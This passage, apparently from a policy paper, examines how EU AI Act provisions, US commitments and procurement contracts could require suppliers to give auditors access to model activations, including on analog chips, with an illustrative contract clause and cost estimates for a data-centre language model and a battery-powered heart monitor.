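The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and many medical devices, separately from general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Other articles require automatic event logs and technical documentation that describes the hardware the system will run on. None of these provisions mentions activations, and a supplier could comply with a chip that exposes none. Kashif and colleagues object that the documentation rules assume fixed weights that someone can inspect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed most high-risk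 duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

The rules for general-purpose models go further. They have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 92* summarises that article as letting the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. As means of access, the article mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means".

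The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on August 10, 2026. It allows the Commission to request weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The word "activations" doesn't appear in the article on access, but they are surely part of a model's state, and causal experiments require modifying them. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, and providers must make sure that technical constraints don't materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A provider whose chips expose no activations might therefore have to run the model on other hardware for the evaluators, though it is not yet clear whether the Commission will read the rule this way.

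One official text that names activations is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise their evaluation teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

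Developers don't have to follow the Code, because they can demonstrate compliance in other ways. The promise also covers only evaluations, not monitoring while people use the model, so a signatory could give evaluators activations from a GPU and serve the public from an analog chip. But under the Code, evaluations should be valid outside the test environment, and one way to show this is to document how that environment differs from real use. A change from digital to analog hardware seems worth documenting. The Code's other references to hardware are mainly in its security measures, such as protected processors that keep weights encrypted. These processors can also keep outsiders from reading activations.

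### US commitments and purchasing policy

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies to have internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to verify them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. The companies are to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

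Neither account mentions activations or chips. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Their contracts will probably determine what they can see, so a company that wanted to offer access to activations could write it into the standards due in January.

A US executive order of June 2026 also requests about a month with advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In a September letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still pressing the administration to publish its framework for reviewing these models. Until the administration does, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers may look at a model's internals.

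The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets federal purchasing policy, which relies mostly on documents and tests. In April 2025 it issued M-25-22, a general memorandum on buying AI. That July, an executive order against ideological bias in language models directed OMB to accept system prompts, specifications or evaluations as evidence and, where practicable, to avoid requiring vendors to disclose weights. OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. An agency could ask for activations without asking for weights, but it would have to write the terms itself.

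### An illustrative contract clause

A workable clause needs numbers, because a promise of "adequate" access invites a dispute. The numbers can go in a schedule that changes from product to product, while the terms stay the same:

1. The supplier will provide activations from the layers that the schedule lists.
2. The supplier will state the number format and typical error of each reading. On agreed test inputs, an agreed probe applied to the readings must reach the detection and false-alarm rates in the schedule.
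3. The supplier will provide readings for a stated share of inputs, which the buyer selects.
4. Readings will arrive within a stated time.
5. The supplier will keep a calibration record for each chip, with dates, measured drift and corrections.
6. The supplier will give notice before changing the weights. If the chip learns during use, the supplier will also save its weights at stated intervals.
7. If the supplier can't meet terms 1 to 4, it may offer a substitute. The buyer will approve the substitute only after comparing it with the chip on the test inputs.
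8. Both parties will protect readings as strictly as the inputs that produced them, and delete them after a stated period.

The second term requires that a probe work on the readings, but it doesn't specify the circuit. A supplier can't meet it with a text monitor unless the buyer has approved one as a substitute. Under the third term, the buyer selects the inputs so that the supplier can't prepare for them.

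A government department might rent a language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and its staff might hold a million 4,000-token conversations with it a day. A hospital might buy wearable heart monitors that run on a coin cell. Each monitor would contain an analog chip that has two hidden layers of 512 values, like IBM's keyword network, and classifies the wearer's heartbeat once per second.

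| Term | Language model in a data centre | Battery-powered heart monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One for a live probe, all 32 for investigations | Both hidden layers |
| Precision | The 16-bit values that the next layer uses | 8 bits, with the probe tested on several units |
| Sampling rate | Every token at one layer; all layers for 1 conversation in 1,000 | 1 classification in 1,000 |
| Delay | Before the user sees the answer; one day for investigations | Until the device next connects to a phone |
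| Calibration records | Software versions, plus drift for any analog chips | Weekly results on stored test heartbeats |
| Weight changes | Ten working days' notice, to allow time to retrain the probe | Learning switched off; notice of every update |
| Approved substitute | Replay on a digital copy for investigations, a text monitor for live use | Replay of the recorded heart signal |
| Data protection | Encrypted, deleted after 30 days | On the device unless the wearer's doctor needs it |

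Storage for the language model depends mostly on the sampling rate. One layer of one conversation takes 33 megabytes, which the probe can discard at once. Saving all 32 layers takes about 1 gigabyte per conversation. The sample of 1 in 1,000 adds 1 terabyte a day, or roughly 31 terabytes over the 30 days, and saving every conversation would add a thousand times as much. If the department rents from a software company that rents its chips from a cloud provider, each contract in the chain has to include the same terms. Otherwise, the department's right to activations will bind only a firm that doesn't have them.

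On the heart monitor, the radio is the problem because it uses far more energy than the converter. By Murmann's formula, digitising 1,024 hidden values at 8 bits uses about 0.9 nanojoules, while sending them uses about 410,000 nanojoules if the radio uses 50 nanojoules per bit. Sending the values for every classification would use 35 joules a day and drain a 2,400-joule coin cell in about ten weeks, even if the rest of the device used nothing. Sending them for 1 in 1,000 classifications would use a negligible amount of energy.

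The hospital may still prefer the substitute. A heart signal sampled 250 times per second, at 2 bytes per sample, takes up 500 bytes per second, about half as much as the hidden activations. A device could hold the last 24 hours in 43 megabytes of memory. An investigator could then examine a heartbeat that the chip wrongly classified as normal, which a device that records only around its own alarms would miss. Digitising the signal at 12 effective bits takes 4.5 nanojoules per second by the same formula. Even a converter that used a thousand times as much energy would need only 0.4 joules a day, so leaving the converter out would save little power.

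The 24-hour log reduces the wearer's privacy. Kiener and colleagues say that one strength of analog devices is that they can process data on the spot and keep little of it, and the log gives up some of that. They also warn that analog hardware is hard to reprogram, which makes requests to erase personal data harder to honour. If a monitor had learned from its wearer, deleting the log would leave what it had learned in its weights, but switching learning off avoids this problem.

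Suppliers will worry that auditors could leak their models. They can secure the readout port and have auditors work on the supplier's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the developer runs the finished tests on the real one. A chipmaker could do something similar with a simulated chip, if the simulation included realistic noise.

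### Procurement compared with a rule on high-stakes use

The same schedule could go into a regulation that applies to everyone who uses AI for a stated purpose, such as diagnosing patients.

| | Condition of purchase | Rule on high-stakes use |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The suppliers of one buyer | Everyone who uses AI for that purpose, whoever made the system |
| Who pays first | The buyer, through a higher price | The users, who may pass it on to customers |
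| Enforcement | Withheld payment, damages, cancellation | Inspections, fines, bans |
| If no supplier complies | The buyer takes a substitute, chooses other hardware or goes without | The use stops, unless the rule allows a substitute or more time |

New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur examine, is an example of a rule on use. Since 2023 it has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year, with penalties of up to $1,500 per instance. The duty falls on the employer, so a supplier can't escape it by changing the model or the chip. But the city's rules call for "statistically significant" data without specifying which statistical model to use, and they leave the auditor to work out what access the audit needs, so two honest auditors could reach different verdicts on the same tool. A rule that required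 access to activations would have the same weakness if it didn't specify which layers to read, how accurately, and with how much delay.

A rule on use can also cover small systems that other laws don't. The Commission's powers to inspect a model's state cover general-purpose models, which mostly run on GPUs and have digital copies. The heart monitor's network isn't general-purpose, so those powers don't apply to it. The high-risk rules probably would apply, but they don't require access to activations.

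Procurement is quicker to try and easier to correct, because a buyer can change a bad schedule in the next contract. Its weakness is that some buyers have little leverage. A chipmaker that sells most of its output elsewhere can ignore one hospital, but a defence ministry or a group of hospitals that buy together is harder to ignore. An agency that pays for a chip's development, as DARPA does with converter-free analog networks, has even more leverage because it can ask for readout on the prototypes before the design is final.

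The two approaches differ most when nobody can comply. The operator of a data-centre model can nearly always run it on GPUs instead, giving up some speed and energy savings. A battery-powered device may have no such fallback, so a strict rule could leave patients without a monitor that works well. The European Commission's Code addresses a similar problem, a shortage of qualified outside evaluators. A developer that can't find one despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, may go ahead but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

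An access requirement could use this procedure. If an open call finds no compliant supplier, the buyer or user could accept a substitute and count the missing evidence against the system. A buyer who never wanted access could abuse this exception by setting a schedule that no chip can meet. Publishing each exception, with its reasons and an end date, would make such abuse harder and show chipmakers that customers are waiting for a chip with readout.
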